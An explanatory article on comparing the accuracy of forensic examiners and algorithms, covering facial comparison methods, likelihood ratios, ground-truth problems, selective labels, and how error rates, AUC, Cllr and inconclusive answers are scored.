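# Forensic experts and algorithms: which is more accurate, and how to compare them fairly

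## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Forensic comparison is the work of judging whether two items have the same source, for example whether two photographs show the same face, two recordings contain the same voice, or two cartridge cases were fired by the same gun. A related task is deciding whether a recording is genuine. Trained people have done this work for more than a century, mostly by eye and ear. An examiner is a person professionally trained to make these judgements, and an algorithm is any computer method that returns a score or a decision on the same material. Both now contribute to criminal cases, so their relative accuracy matters to anyone a comparison may help to convict or clear. Which is more accurate depends on what "accurate" means.

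### One pair of images, two methods

A security camera records a man robbing a shop. Police arrest a suspect and photograph him in custody. The camera image is small and grainy and shows the face from above, while the custody photograph is sharp and frontal. A laboratory has to assess whether the two images show the same person.

An examiner would normally follow the *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), a US body that drafts forensic standards. The examiner first decides whether each image is good enough to compare. Next comes morphological analysis, a feature-by-feature comparison of the overall face, then the nose, ears and mouth, then smaller parts such as nostrils and ear lobes, then scars, marks and tattoos. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological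 Analysis* (2026) supplies a standard list of these features. The examiner then weighs the similarities and differences and forms an opinion, which a second examiner should review or test independently. OSAC warns against sorting features into types such as "Roman nose", because observers disagree about the types. It also rules out measuring distances and angles on the photographs, and does not accept a general impression that the faces look alike as a method.

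Examiners report their conclusions in words. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) used a seven-point scale that resembles those of working laboratories. It runs from −3 ("the observations strongly support that it is not the same person") through 0, where the observations support neither view, to +3, strong support for the same person. The scale describes how strongly the observations support a conclusion, and leaves open how probable that conclusion is given all the other evidence in the case.

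The algorithm starts from the same two images but does not compare individual features such as noses. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a briefing for US legislators, divides the process into detection, which finds the face in the image; feature extraction, which turns the face into a mathematical representation; and comparison. The representation is a list of numbers called a template, a feature vector or an embedding. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains that the comparison step takes two templates and produces a similarity score, a single number that is higher when the faces are more alike by the algorithm's measure. The hard part is extraction, for which developers train a neural network on very many photographs until pictures of the same person tend to produce similar lists and pictures of different people dissimilar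 ones.

The simplest way to turn a score such as 0.62 into an answer is to set a threshold and treat every pair that scores above it as the same person. Police search systems, which compare one image with a whole database, use a threshold in a similar way. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes it as the setting that determines how similar a stored face must be to enter the list of candidates.

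Forensic laboratories that report to courts have a more informative option, which Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, describe. The expert collects image pairs that resemble the pair in the case in lighting, pose and resolution. Some show one person twice, others show two people. The algorithm scores all of them, and the expert checks how common the case's score is in each group. Suppose scores close to 0.62 are forty times as common among the same-person pairs. Then

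likelihood ratio = (density of the score 0.62 among same-person pairs) ÷ (density of the score 0.62 among different-person pairs) = 40.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observations are if the two items share a source than if they do not. Calculating it still requires human judgement, because somebody has to choose the comparison pairs. In voice comparison, where the method is much the same, Durán and colleagues regard the choice of data as the most important judgement left to the expert. If the expert overlooks a relevant recording condition, the ratio can come out too high or too low.

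Neither a human examiner's judgement nor a neural network's can be fully inspected. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the US president, distinguished objective methods from subjective ones. The steps of an objective method are specific enough for a machine, or a person using little judgement, to carry out, while key steps of a subjective method need significant human judgement. Face examination is subjective because two examiners may notice different features or give the same feature different weight, so PCAST treated the procedure as a "black box" inside the examiner's head. A neural network performs fixed steps, but Durán and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell what its individual parameters represent. They recall a model that distinguished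 wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. A comparison between examiners and algorithms therefore has to rely on results. Testers give both the same pairs of face images, knowing in advance whether each pair shows the same person, and check their answers.

### Pairs, errors and inconclusive answers

A same-source pair is two items from the same person, finger or weapon, and a different-source pair is two items from different ones. Fingerprint researchers call these mated and nonmated pairs. An examiner may judge that the two items share a source (an identification), that they do not (an exclusion), or that the evidence supports neither decision (an inconclusive result).

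| True state of the pair | Answer: same source | Answer: different sources | Answer: inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source | correct identification | false exclusion | no decision |
| Different-source | false identification | correct exclusion | no decision |

Many writers call a false identification a false positive and a false exclusion a false negative. PCAST gave false identifications more weight because they can lead directly to wrongful convictions, though it added that false exclusions can contribute to them as well. A stricter threshold for declaring a match lets in fewer coincidental resemblances but misses more true matches.

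Inconclusive answers make error rates harder to calculate. PCAST gave the example of a method tested 1,000 times, with 990 inconclusive results, 10 false identifications and no correct answers. Dividing 10 by 1,000 gives an error rate of 1%, even though every conclusive answer was wrong, so PCAST advised dividing by the conclusive answers only. However, Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, report that almost all studies of examiners count inconclusive answers as correct. They interpret these answers as forms of "don't know" and consider treating them as missing data, while acknowledging that forensic scientists feel strongly that examiners should be free to give them. This affects comparisons with algorithms because an examiner can decline the hardest pairs, whereas an algorithm with a single threshold classifies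 every pair it can score.

Prevalence is the share of same-source pairs in a set of cases. It affects what share of a method's identifications are wrong, even when the method itself stays the same. Suppose a method identifies 90% of same-source pairs and falsely identifies 5% of different-source pairs, the figures PCAST used to illustrate the two rates. If half of 1,000 pairs are same-source, the method makes 450 correct identifications and 25 false ones, so about one identification in nineteen is wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 pairs are same-source, it makes 18 correct identifications and 49 false ones, so nearly three quarters of its identifications are wrong.

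Even specialists can confuse the false positive rate with the share of identifications that are wrong. *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), an article from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, describes a false positive rate of 0.1% as one wrong answer in every 1,000 identifications. The rate came from 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. The share of identifications that are wrong also depends on how many same-source pairs the examiners received. The mix of pairs matters in test design too, because participants who can guess it can work by elimination. Hahn and colleagues gave participants 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs, an uneven split meant to prevent this.

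A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from prevalence. For the method above, an identification is 90 ÷ 5 = 18 times as probable with a same-source pair as with a different-source pair. Multiplying the odds of a same-source pair before the comparison by 18 gives the odds after it. In the first set, 1 to 1 becomes 18 to 1, and in the second, 1 to 49 becomes 18 to 49. An expert can report the 18 and leave the starting odds, which depend on everything else in the case, to the court.

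### Three meanings of "more accurate"

These terms let us split "which is more accurate?" into three questions, which can have different answers for the same examiner and algorithm.

Ranking ability is how well a person or algorithm places same-source pairs above different-source pairs. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a random same-source pair gets a higher rating than a random different-source pair. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Hahn and colleagues computed AUC directly from the ratings between −3 and +3, and the same calculation works on an algorithm's scores. An advantage of AUC is that it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

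Casework needs thresholds, however, and a method that ranks pairs perfectly can still make many errors. Suppose an algorithm scores every same-source pair above 0.70 and every different-source pair below 0.65, so its AUC is 1. If the laboratory set its threshold at 0.50 using sharper photographs, every different-source pair scoring between 0.50 and 0.65 becomes a false identification. AUC therefore does not show whether examiners or the algorithm make fewer errors at the threshold the laboratory uses.

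People and algorithms are hard to compare here because an operator can set an algorithm's threshold at will, while an examiner's threshold is a habit of judgement that varies from person to person. The trade publication Biometric Update describes an ongoing test of more than 350 face algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with miss rates at a default false match rate of one in a million. No laboratory can set examiners' thresholds to that rate, and an ordinary test could not confirm it. PCAST calculated that a test with no errors in 100 independent comparisons is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%.

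The remaining question is whether experts or algorithms state the strength of the evidence more accurately. Calibration is how closely the stated strength matches the strength that test results support. If a method is well calibrated, a likelihood ratio of 100 turns up 100 times as often for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs. Multiplying all of the method's ratios by ten would leave the ranking of the pairs, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a court would be told that the evidence is ten times stronger than it is. Researchers penalise this kind of misstatement with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr.

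Testers can examine verbal conclusions in the same way. If examiners chose "strongly support" for 60% of same-source pairs and 2% of different-source pairs, the phrase would have a likelihood ratio of 30, regardless of how jurors interpret it.

### Why testing began

Until this century hardly anyone had measured how accurate forensic examiners were. DNA analysis changed that by giving investigators an independent check on older methods. PCAST counted 342 people whom DNA re-examination had exonerated, and many of their convictions had relied in part on faulty forensic testimony. In 2002 the FBI used DNA tests to review hair comparisons from its own cases and found that 11% of the hairs its examiners had matched under the microscope came from different people. Two years later it wrongly linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American with no connection to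 the attack. An internal FBI committee responded in 2006 by recommending black-box tests, in which researchers record examiners' answers to cases where the truth is known, without looking at how the examiners reach them.

The profession's own estimates of its error rate were of little help. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, reasoning that the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. PCAST objected that this assumes every error had been discovered.

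Congress had meanwhile commissioned a general review, which the National Research Council, the study arm of the National Academies, published in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its committee concluded that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It said research on the limits of performance was "sorely needed" in most fields that rely on subjective matching. The committee called for accuracy studies that use realistic cases and a representative sample of examiners and laboratories, and cited the large body of research on how well human observers perform in diagnostic medicine. It also called for research on automated techniques.

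In 2015, President Obama asked PCAST what more science could do for forensic evidence. PCAST's report appeared on 20 September 2016, and the White House (2016) cited wrongful convictions in which forensic science had played a role when presenting it. For subjective methods, PCAST required black-box studies, in which many examiners make many independent comparisons with known answers, using samples like those in real cases, and their errors are counted. PCAST did not accept training and experience as a substitute. For objective methods, it thought scientists could check each step separately. That approach suits the analysis of a simple DNA sample better than it suits a neural network, whose steps are exact but hard to interpret one at a time, so neural networks need outcome tests as much as examiners do. Khan and Carriquiry list black-box studies done since then in several disciplines.

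### Three positions on who should decide

Opinions on what to do with the results fall into three broad groups. The first is that validated algorithms should replace expert judgement wherever they exist. PCAST leaned this way when it called objective methods generally preferable and said that they can replace subjective ones. It cited the change in how courts judge drunkenness as a precedent. Courts once relied on police officers' descriptions of behaviour and breath, but chemical tests later replaced these.

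Others would keep the examiner as the decision-maker. OSAC defines facial comparison as a manual process that a human conducts, excludes recognition algorithms from the scope of its guide, and says that no standard can replace knowledge and skill acquired through education, training and experience. On this view, software may help find a suspect, but the opinion given in court should come from a person who can explain and defend it.

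The third camp wants to combine experts and algorithms, which can be done in at least two ways. The expert can choose the relevant data and leave the comparison to the algorithm, as in the likelihood-ratio procedure above. Or each can judge the pair independently, after which somebody merges the judgements, which researchers call fusion. Durán and colleagues report that a growing number of forensic scientists already run automatic speaker recognition alongside the human method. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested whether people, machines or the two in collaboration identify faces most accurately.

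## How the correct answer is known

Phillips and colleagues could mark the answers in their face test because they knew beforehand which pairs showed the same person. Testers call this knowledge the ground truth. The best way to get it is to make or collect the test items oneself. The other sources, from best to worst, are later evidence such as DNA, a confession or verdict, agreement among experts, and the output of another machine. Weaker sources are likely to put more mistakes in the answer key, some favoring examiners and others favoring algorithms.

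### Items made or collected under control

A researcher who takes a volunteer's fingerprints, or fires a gun and collects the cartridge cases, knows where each item came from without comparing anything. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) point out in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* that this makes some answers provably wrong. If an examiner concludes that two prints came from the same person, but the researchers took them from different people, that is an error whatever the reasoning. This answer key gives neither examiners nor algorithms an advantage, because neither helped create it.

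Record-keeping errors can still occur. For an FBI-funded study of fingerprint examiners in 2022, researchers collected 150 latent prints (finger marks left on a surface) from 150 fingers of 23 people. They planned 150 same-source and 150 different-source pairs. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report that a file-naming error put one latent print into two different-source pairs. The final set had 149 same-source and 151 different-source pairs.

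The published data give the true source of that pair, so the slip did little harm. Examiners gave 2,830 answers on the same-source pairs, about 19 per pair, so if one different-source pair had been labelled same-source without anyone noticing, about 19 correct exclusions could have been counted as false. Labelling a same-source pair as different-source would be worse, because each different-source pair drew about 75 answers. If all 75 examiners correctly identified the mislabelled pair, the false identification rate would rise by about 0.65 percentage points, more than four times the rate of 6 in 4,083 from the FBI's earlier black-box study.

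Police files hold far more prints and photographs than volunteers can supply, but the names in them are less reliable because people lie about who they are and clerks mistype. NIST's *Operational Ground-Truth* (2012), a talk on fingerprint files, reported more than 3,000 duplicate identities among 1.68 million supposedly different people. When one person is on file under two names, a good algorithm will match the two records, and the answer key will count this as a false match. Suppose an algorithm compares 100 million pairs from supposedly different people and makes 10 real false matches. If it also matches 30 pairs that are undetected duplicates, the testers will count 40 false matches. A worse algorithm that made the same 10 real false matches but missed half of the duplicates would appear to make only 25.

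Wrong labels can also inflate the number of missed matches, if a pair labelled as one person shows two people. When NIST (2019) added police photographs with much better identity labels to its face recognition tests, it found substantially lower miss rates than in its earlier reports. It had previously counted some label errors as algorithm errors.

The drawback of controlled items is that they may not look like real evidence. Student volunteers sit still for a photograph, and the prints of 23 people cover only a little of the variety that a laboratory sees. *Rifling Through the Evidence*, an Undark article on firearms analysis, describes this problem at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which slips test samples into its examiners' normal work. Three of the 11 examiners spotted some of the mock samples. One noticed that a gun smelled too old for the case it supposedly came from. Peter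 Stout, the laboratory's head, said his staff were trying to produce bullets that look as though they had gone through a person and hit a wall, unlike the "pretty bullets" from a shooting tank. Clean test material probably favours an algorithm trained on similar material, because it doesn't test what examiners have learned from damaged evidence.

Knowing the true source of a sample doesn't settle whether an inconclusive answer is correct. If a smudged print comes from the suspect, an examiner who identifies him is right and one who excludes him is wrong, but nobody can say whether a third examiner should have called the comparison inconclusive. Hicklin and colleagues conclude that researchers have to rely on what most examiners do, but examiners often differ. In the FBI's earlier black-box study, every examiner reached a conclusion on 18% of the image pairs, none did on 22%, and they split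 on the remaining 60%.

Unanimity also depends on how many examiners answer. Hicklin and colleagues took seven pairs on which 9 to 15 examiners had all agreed and gave each pair to at least 25 more. The examiners were no longer unanimous on any of the seven. In a palm-print study that Khan and Carriquiry reanalysed, when one examiner marked a pair as inconclusive, another reached a decision on it 61% of the time.

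### Proof that arrives later

The correct answer in casework is not known at the time, but later evidence sometimes reveals it, as in the FBI's review of hair comparisons. For this, Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, reviewed 170 hair examinations from 1996 to 2000. Examiners using microscopes had associated 80 of the hairs with a particular person. Mitochondrial DNA ruled out that person for nine of them, so 11% of these matches were wrong.

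DNA analysis does not rely on how a hair looks, so using it as the answer key favours neither the examiner nor an image-comparing algorithm. Barring a laboratory mix-up, a mismatch in mitochondrial DNA shows that the hair came from someone else. But a match does not prove whose hair it is, because relatives on the mother's side share the same mitochondrial DNA, and unrelated people sometimes do too. The nine wrong associations are therefore a minimum. DNA also cannot answer many other forensic questions, such as which gun fired a bullet.

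Confessions are easier to obtain, but the method being tested often helps to produce them. The best-known example is the polygraph, or lie detector. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan describe the critics' argument in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* Police interrogate suspects who fail the test, and some confess. They don't interrogate suspects who pass, so a guilty person who passes has no occasion to confess and the error goes undetected.

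Suppose 100 guilty people take the test and 70 fail it. If half of those 70 confess under questioning, the files will contain 35 confirmed liars, all of whom failed the test. A study based on those files would find that the test catches 100% of liars, when it catches 70%. Innocent people who fail rarely confess, so most of those errors are missing from the files too. Krapohl and colleagues quote the psychologist William Iacono, who wrote that a typical examiner would build up "a personal record of almost unblemished accuracy".

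The researchers, all three of whom had worked on polygraph testing for the US government, then tested whether this happens in practice. They compared guilty suspects in US Army criminal investigations who had confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators had caught in other ways, such as through forensic evidence. If confessions came mainly from the easy cases, the people who confessed should have failed the test more clearly, but the researchers found no difference. This is evidence against a large bias. However, both groups include only people whose guilt was discovered, so they leave out liars who passed the test and were never caught.

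Polygraph examiners can also be too quick to count their own results as confirmed. Krapohl and colleagues describe a study of Vancouver police cases by Christopher Patrick and Iacono, who found that an examiner had counted a case as confirmed when the suspect admitted to a different crime from the one in the test questions. Using confessions as the answer key favours whoever decided which suspects to interrogate, as well as any algorithm trained on those decisions.

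Verdicts have a similar weakness. *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* introduced 121 video clips from real trials, labelled as truthful or deceptive. Defendants' clips were labelled deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal. But a guilty defendant can say true things, juries convict innocent people, and an acquittal may only mean that there was too little evidence. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) reports 60–75% accuracy for the computer classifiers and 62% for human observers. The classifiers learned from clips labelled in the same way, so they may have picked up what makes juries disbelieve a witness, and the result is weak evidence that they detect lies better than people.

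Research on lying often uses labels that cannot be verified. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that detects lies in text and found that only 36, or about 12%, used statements whose truth could be verified. Compared with reports using verifiable labels, reported accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower where labels were inferred from evidence such as judges' decisions, and about 6 points higher where researchers had told participants to lie or tell the truth but could not check that they did. These differences are as large as the gains from many improvements to the software would be.

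### Answer keys written by experts or machines

When there is no independent proof of the correct answer, testers often ask several experts and treat the majority answer as correct. Any disagreement with the majority then counts as an error, so no algorithm can score higher than the panel's majority answer. Suppose a misleading feature leads the whole panel to the wrong answer on 10 of 100 pairs. An algorithm that gets all 100 right will score 90%, while another examiner who makes only the same 10 mistakes will score 100%.

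When experts disagree among themselves, scoring them against the majority answer can hide their skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a simple model. If experts split three to two on a case, another expert with the same training should agree with the majority about 60% of the time. Somebody tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time, so the expert looks barely better than chance.

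In one study of 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists supplied the answer key and three others read the same images. The three matched the key about 95% of the time where the five had agreed unanimously, but only 63% of the time where the five had split three to two. In spotting medical devices on the X-rays, the radiologists' score (from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed and false findings) fell from 0.98 on the unanimous cases to 0.72 on the split ones. The AI models scored about 0.76 on both, so they were far behind the radiologists on the unanimous cases and slightly ahead on the split ones, a difference that an average over all the images would have hidden.

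Two answer keys made by experts can also differ. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI classifier. Marked against the labels in the public database that supplied the images, the students scored 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then marked the same answers against a new key made by a radiologist and two trainees, who found 23 of the images too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

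Most of the original gain had come from the 23 uncertain images. The classifier had learned from the same database, so on those images it steered students towards the database's answers. The new answer key isn't necessarily better, since its three makers often disagreed before they discussed the cases. But the experiment shows that a conclusion about AI can depend on which experts wrote the key.

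The same problem arises whenever an algorithm has trained on labels from the same source as the test's answer key. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people and AI scoring sleep recordings, addressed it by adding a second key. The first key came from the clinical experts whose labels had trained the AI. The second combined the participants' own unaided answers, so it removes the AI's advantage but may give the participants a smaller one.

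Labels from another algorithm are the weakest kind. That algorithm's mistakes go into the answer key, and a similar algorithm will repeat them and be marked correct. This can happen even when people check the labels. To find duplicate identities in its fingerprint files, NIST ran a matching algorithm over all the records and had people inspect its unexpected results. The inspectors could throw out false alarms but could not notice duplicates the algorithm had missed. If it missed five, those five pairs stayed in the key as different people. Another algorithm of the same type would probably miss them too and be marked correct. An examiner or a different kind of algorithm that recognised them would be marked as making five false identifications.

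### Cases that nobody followed up

The polygraph files have a gap because the test result decided which suspects police questioned, and so whose guilt came to light. The same kind of gap appears wherever a human decision determines whether anybody learns the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and used bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Nobody knows what the people kept in jail would have done, so the records cannot show whether an algorithm that would have released them was right.

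Suppose a police unit has 1,000 pairs of face images that might match. An examiner picks 100 to pursue, and detectives find that 80 are correct. Later somebody runs an algorithm on the same 1,000 pairs, and it also picks 100, including 60 from the examiner's list.

| Who picked the pair | Pairs | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner and algorithm | 60 | 54 |
| Examiner only | 40 | 26 |
| Algorithm only | 40 | unknown, 0 to 40 |
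| Neither | 860 | unknown |

The algorithm's total is between 54 and 94 and the examiner's is 80, so the algorithm could be much worse or clearly better. Going through the files more carefully will not show which. The files favor the examiner in a second way, because they show no missed matches when any match the examiner missed would be among the 900 pairs that nobody investigated.

Some of this comparison is still possible, as D'Amour (2025) explains with a lending example in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. If an algorithm is stricter than the loan officers, the lender can check its extra refusals against repayment records, because those borrowers did get loans. If the algorithm is more lenient, there are no repayment records for the extra people it would accept. Similarly, in the table, the detectives' files show how many of the examiner's 40 extra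 picks were right, but contain nothing on the algorithm's 40 extra picks.

D'Amour describes a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows the range by randomly giving some human decision-makers AI help and others none. The method still leaves a range, partly because people may act on things they never write down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has the same limitation when a judge has seen information that the algorithm lacks. To get a single figure, its method has to assume that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision to follow one up was unrelated to how it would turn out, which is a strong assumption to make about an experienced detective.

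The problem affects training as well as testing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that an algorithm trained on such records learns what happens in the cases people chose, which may differ from the full set of cases. A face algorithm trained only on pursued matches would learn little about the pairs that examiners tend to dismiss.

The checking rules at fingerprint laboratories create a similar gap. According to Hicklin and colleagues, US laboratories have a second examiner verify identifications, but only some verify other conclusions. A false identification therefore has a fair chance of being caught, while a false exclusion may never be re-examined. Counting only the mistakes a laboratory has caught would make false exclusions seem rarer than they are. Having a second examiner check a random sample of exclusions would help, although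 that check would rely on agreement between experts.

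## Scoring people and algorithms on one scale

Even with a reliable answer key, testers have to score two different kinds of answer. In the robbery case, the examiner might report strong support for the same person, while the algorithm returns a similarity score of 0.62. Testers can't tell from these answers which is stronger. Another algorithm might give the same pair 0.91 or 14, because each developer's scale is arbitrary. The examiner's phrases are ranked, but the distance between them isn't fixed, and two examiners may use the same phrase for different amounts of evidence.

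Testers can convert the answers of both people and algorithms into yes-or-no decisions and count the errors, compare only the order in which each ranks the pairs, or convert both sets of answers into likelihood ratios. Each method discards different information, so the choice of method can change which one scores better.

### Error rates at a threshold

Counting errors is the most direct approach. The tester sets a threshold for the algorithm, treats the examiner's identifications and exclusions as decisions, and calculates how often the algorithm and the examiner each made a false identification or a false exclusion. These rates measure how accurate the decisions are at the threshold in use, which is what matters most to a suspect.

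Error counts ignore how strongly each answer was stated. In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) object that counting errors treats a likelihood ratio of 2 the same as one of 2,000, and a listener's "maybe" the same as "very sure", although a court would react very differently to each.

Error rates also depend on caution as well as ability. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a simple model to the answers in the FBI's earlier fingerprint study. In the model, each pair of prints gives the examiner an impression of similarity, and the examiner identifies any pair above a threshold. Impressions of different-source pairs form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and impressions of same-source pairs form a wider curve centred on 3.52. The threshold that best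 fitted the real answers was 2.97, where an identification has a likelihood ratio of about 500. If the examiner lowers the threshold to 2 with no change in ability, the false identification rate rises from about 0.15% to about 2.2%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 38.7. Thompson warns that an examiner's threshold could drop without the examiner noticing, for example after hearing that the suspect has confessed.

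To remove the effect of the threshold, researchers often report the equal-error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of same-source pairs missed equals the share of different-source pairs falsely matched. This allows a fair comparison between algorithms with strict and lenient thresholds, but it also hides any bias towards one answer. In one study that Basu and colleagues review, some untrained listeners missed 13% of same-speaker pairs and others missed 90%, largely because some tended to say "same" and others "different". An equal-error rate would correct for those habits, but nobody corrects for them when a listener sits as a judge in court.

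### Ranking with AUC

The AUC also avoids choosing a threshold. Suppose a judge, who could be a person or a program, gives these likelihood ratios to eight pairs:

| True state | Likelihood ratios |
|---|---|
| Same-source | 100, 10, 2, 0.5 |
| Different-source | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 2 |

There are 16 ways to compare one same-source pair with one different-source pair. The same-source pair has the higher value in 13 of them, the two tie in 2, and it has the lower value in 1. Counting each tie as half gives 14 out of 16, so the AUC is 0.875.

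The AUC measures only how well scores rank same-source pairs above different-source pairs. In Thompson's model, the examiner's AUC is about 0.97 at either threshold, even though false identifications are far more common at the lower one.

The AUC can also favour whichever side has the finer scale. If the judge above must say "same" for values over 1 and "different" for values under 1, three of the four same-source pairs and one of the four different-source pairs get "same". The judge perceives the pairs exactly as before, but the AUC falls to 0.75 because many more comparisons end in ties. An examiner limited to three conclusions is at a similar disadvantage against an algorithm that reports scores to six decimal places. Testers can reduce this disadvantage by asking examiners for finer ratings, or by grouping the algorithm's scores into as many categories as the examiners use.

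Multiplying all eight likelihood ratios by 100 doesn't change their order, so the AUC is still 0.875. The equal-error rate stays at 25%, because the threshold rises by the same factor. But three of the four different-source pairs now have likelihood ratios of 10, 50 and 200, which wrongly support a common source, and the fourth has a neutral value of 1. A court that took these numbers at face value would be badly misled in most cases involving an innocent suspect.

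### Penalising misstated strength with Cllr

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, was designed for this problem. Basu and colleagues describe it as a standard measure for forensic systems that report likelihood ratios. The formula is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the different-source pairs],

where LR is the likelihood ratio given to each pair. A same-source pair adds almost nothing if its ratio is large and a lot if it is close to zero. Different-source pairs work the other way round. Averaging the two groups separately stops the larger group from dominating.

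In the original example, the same-source pairs have penalties of 0.01, 0.14, 0.58 and 1.58, which average 0.58. The different-source pairs have the same four penalties, so the Cllr is also 0.58. Multiplying every likelihood ratio by 100 lowers the same-source average to 0.01 but raises the different-source average to 4.45. The Cllr, which is half the sum of the two averages, rises to 2.23.

A judge who answered 1 to every pair would give no information and would score exactly 1. The judge with the inflated ratios therefore does worse than one who gives no information, despite ranking the pairs as well as before. Dividing every ratio by 100 would correct the inflation. Testers calibrate a system by fitting a formula that turns its raw scores into likelihood ratios, using pairs with known answers. They should fit it on different people or items from those in the test. When Basu and colleagues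 scored a pair of recordings, they left the speakers in that pair out of the calibration data.

Cllr has weaknesses too. The score alone doesn't show whether a bad result comes from poor ranking or poor calibration, so testers should report the AUC beside it. The penalty for a wrong answer also has no upper limit. If an examiner claims absolute certainty that two prints have different sources and is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0 and the Cllr is infinite, however good the other answers were. If an algorithm has been calibrated on recordings like those in the test and the people have had no such feedback, a gap in Cllr partly reflects that calibration.

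The biggest practical problem is that Cllr is calculated from likelihood ratios, which few people are used to giving. Basu and colleagues asked their listeners for them. Each listener filled in one of two boxes, stating how many times more likely the voices' properties were if one man was speaking than if two were, or the reverse. The researchers deliberately suggested no numbers. They concede that some listeners may have written down how certain they felt instead, but the answers had no upper limit and could be scored with the same formula as the voice software's output.

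### The dispute over inconclusive answers

Examiners often give inconclusive answers. According to *A call for open science in forensics*, these made up well over 40% of the answers in the FBI/Ames study, a large test of US firearms examiners. Laboratories also differ in how readily they call a comparison inconclusive. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* found stark differences between regions with different norms for training and reporting. Most US firearms examiners use the scale of conclusions from AFTE, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners.

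How to score these answers has divided researchers since about 2019. An invented examiner who compares 200 pairs shows how much depends on it.

| True state | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 same-source pairs | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| 100 different-source pairs | 2 | 38 | 60 |

| How inconclusives are scored | False identification rate | False exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
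| Left out | 2 ÷ 62 = 3.2% | 5 ÷ 75 = 6.7% |
| Counted as correct | 2 ÷ 100 = 2% | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| Counted as errors | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |
| Reported separately | 2%, plus 38% inconclusive | 5%, plus 25% inconclusive |

PCAST advised leaving inconclusive results out of error rates so that they could not dilute the errors. Critics reply that this hides how seldom a method gives a useful answer. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study with a false positive rate of 1%. Examiners in that study excluded only 65% of different-source pairs and called 34% inconclusive, but the 1% rate alone suggests that they recognised 99%.

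Leaving inconclusives out can also produce absurd results. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) reports separately on the FBI/Ames examiners who never excluded a bullet or cartridge case based on its fine individual marks. Some laboratories may forbid such exclusions, as the FBI does unless examiners have a gun of the same make and model. Examiners who never make them can answer a different-source pair only with "inconclusive" or a mistake. This group's false positive rate on bullets was 100% with inconclusives left out and 0.4% with them counted as correct.

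Published studies usually count inconclusive results as correct. The argument is that a smudged print or a battered bullet may not contain enough information, and an examiner who says so has done the job properly. *Blind testing in firearms*, a paper on test samples hidden in casework, compares an inconclusive result with the detection limit in toxicology, the level below which a laboratory cannot measure a drug. But it also accepts that an inconclusive result may indicate an error when the material should have allowed an answer.

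This scoring rule rewards examiners for not answering. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, imagine a method that returns "inconclusive" for every pair. It is useless, but its error rates are zero, the same as a perfect method's. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, write that examiners who know the scoring rule have a reason to skip the hardest cases. *The Neglected Error* (2024) cites psychologist Nicholas Scurich's 2022 argument that treating inconclusives as non-errors biases the published rates, and adds that answering "inconclusive" instead of excluding a pair could make the false negative rate look lower than it is.

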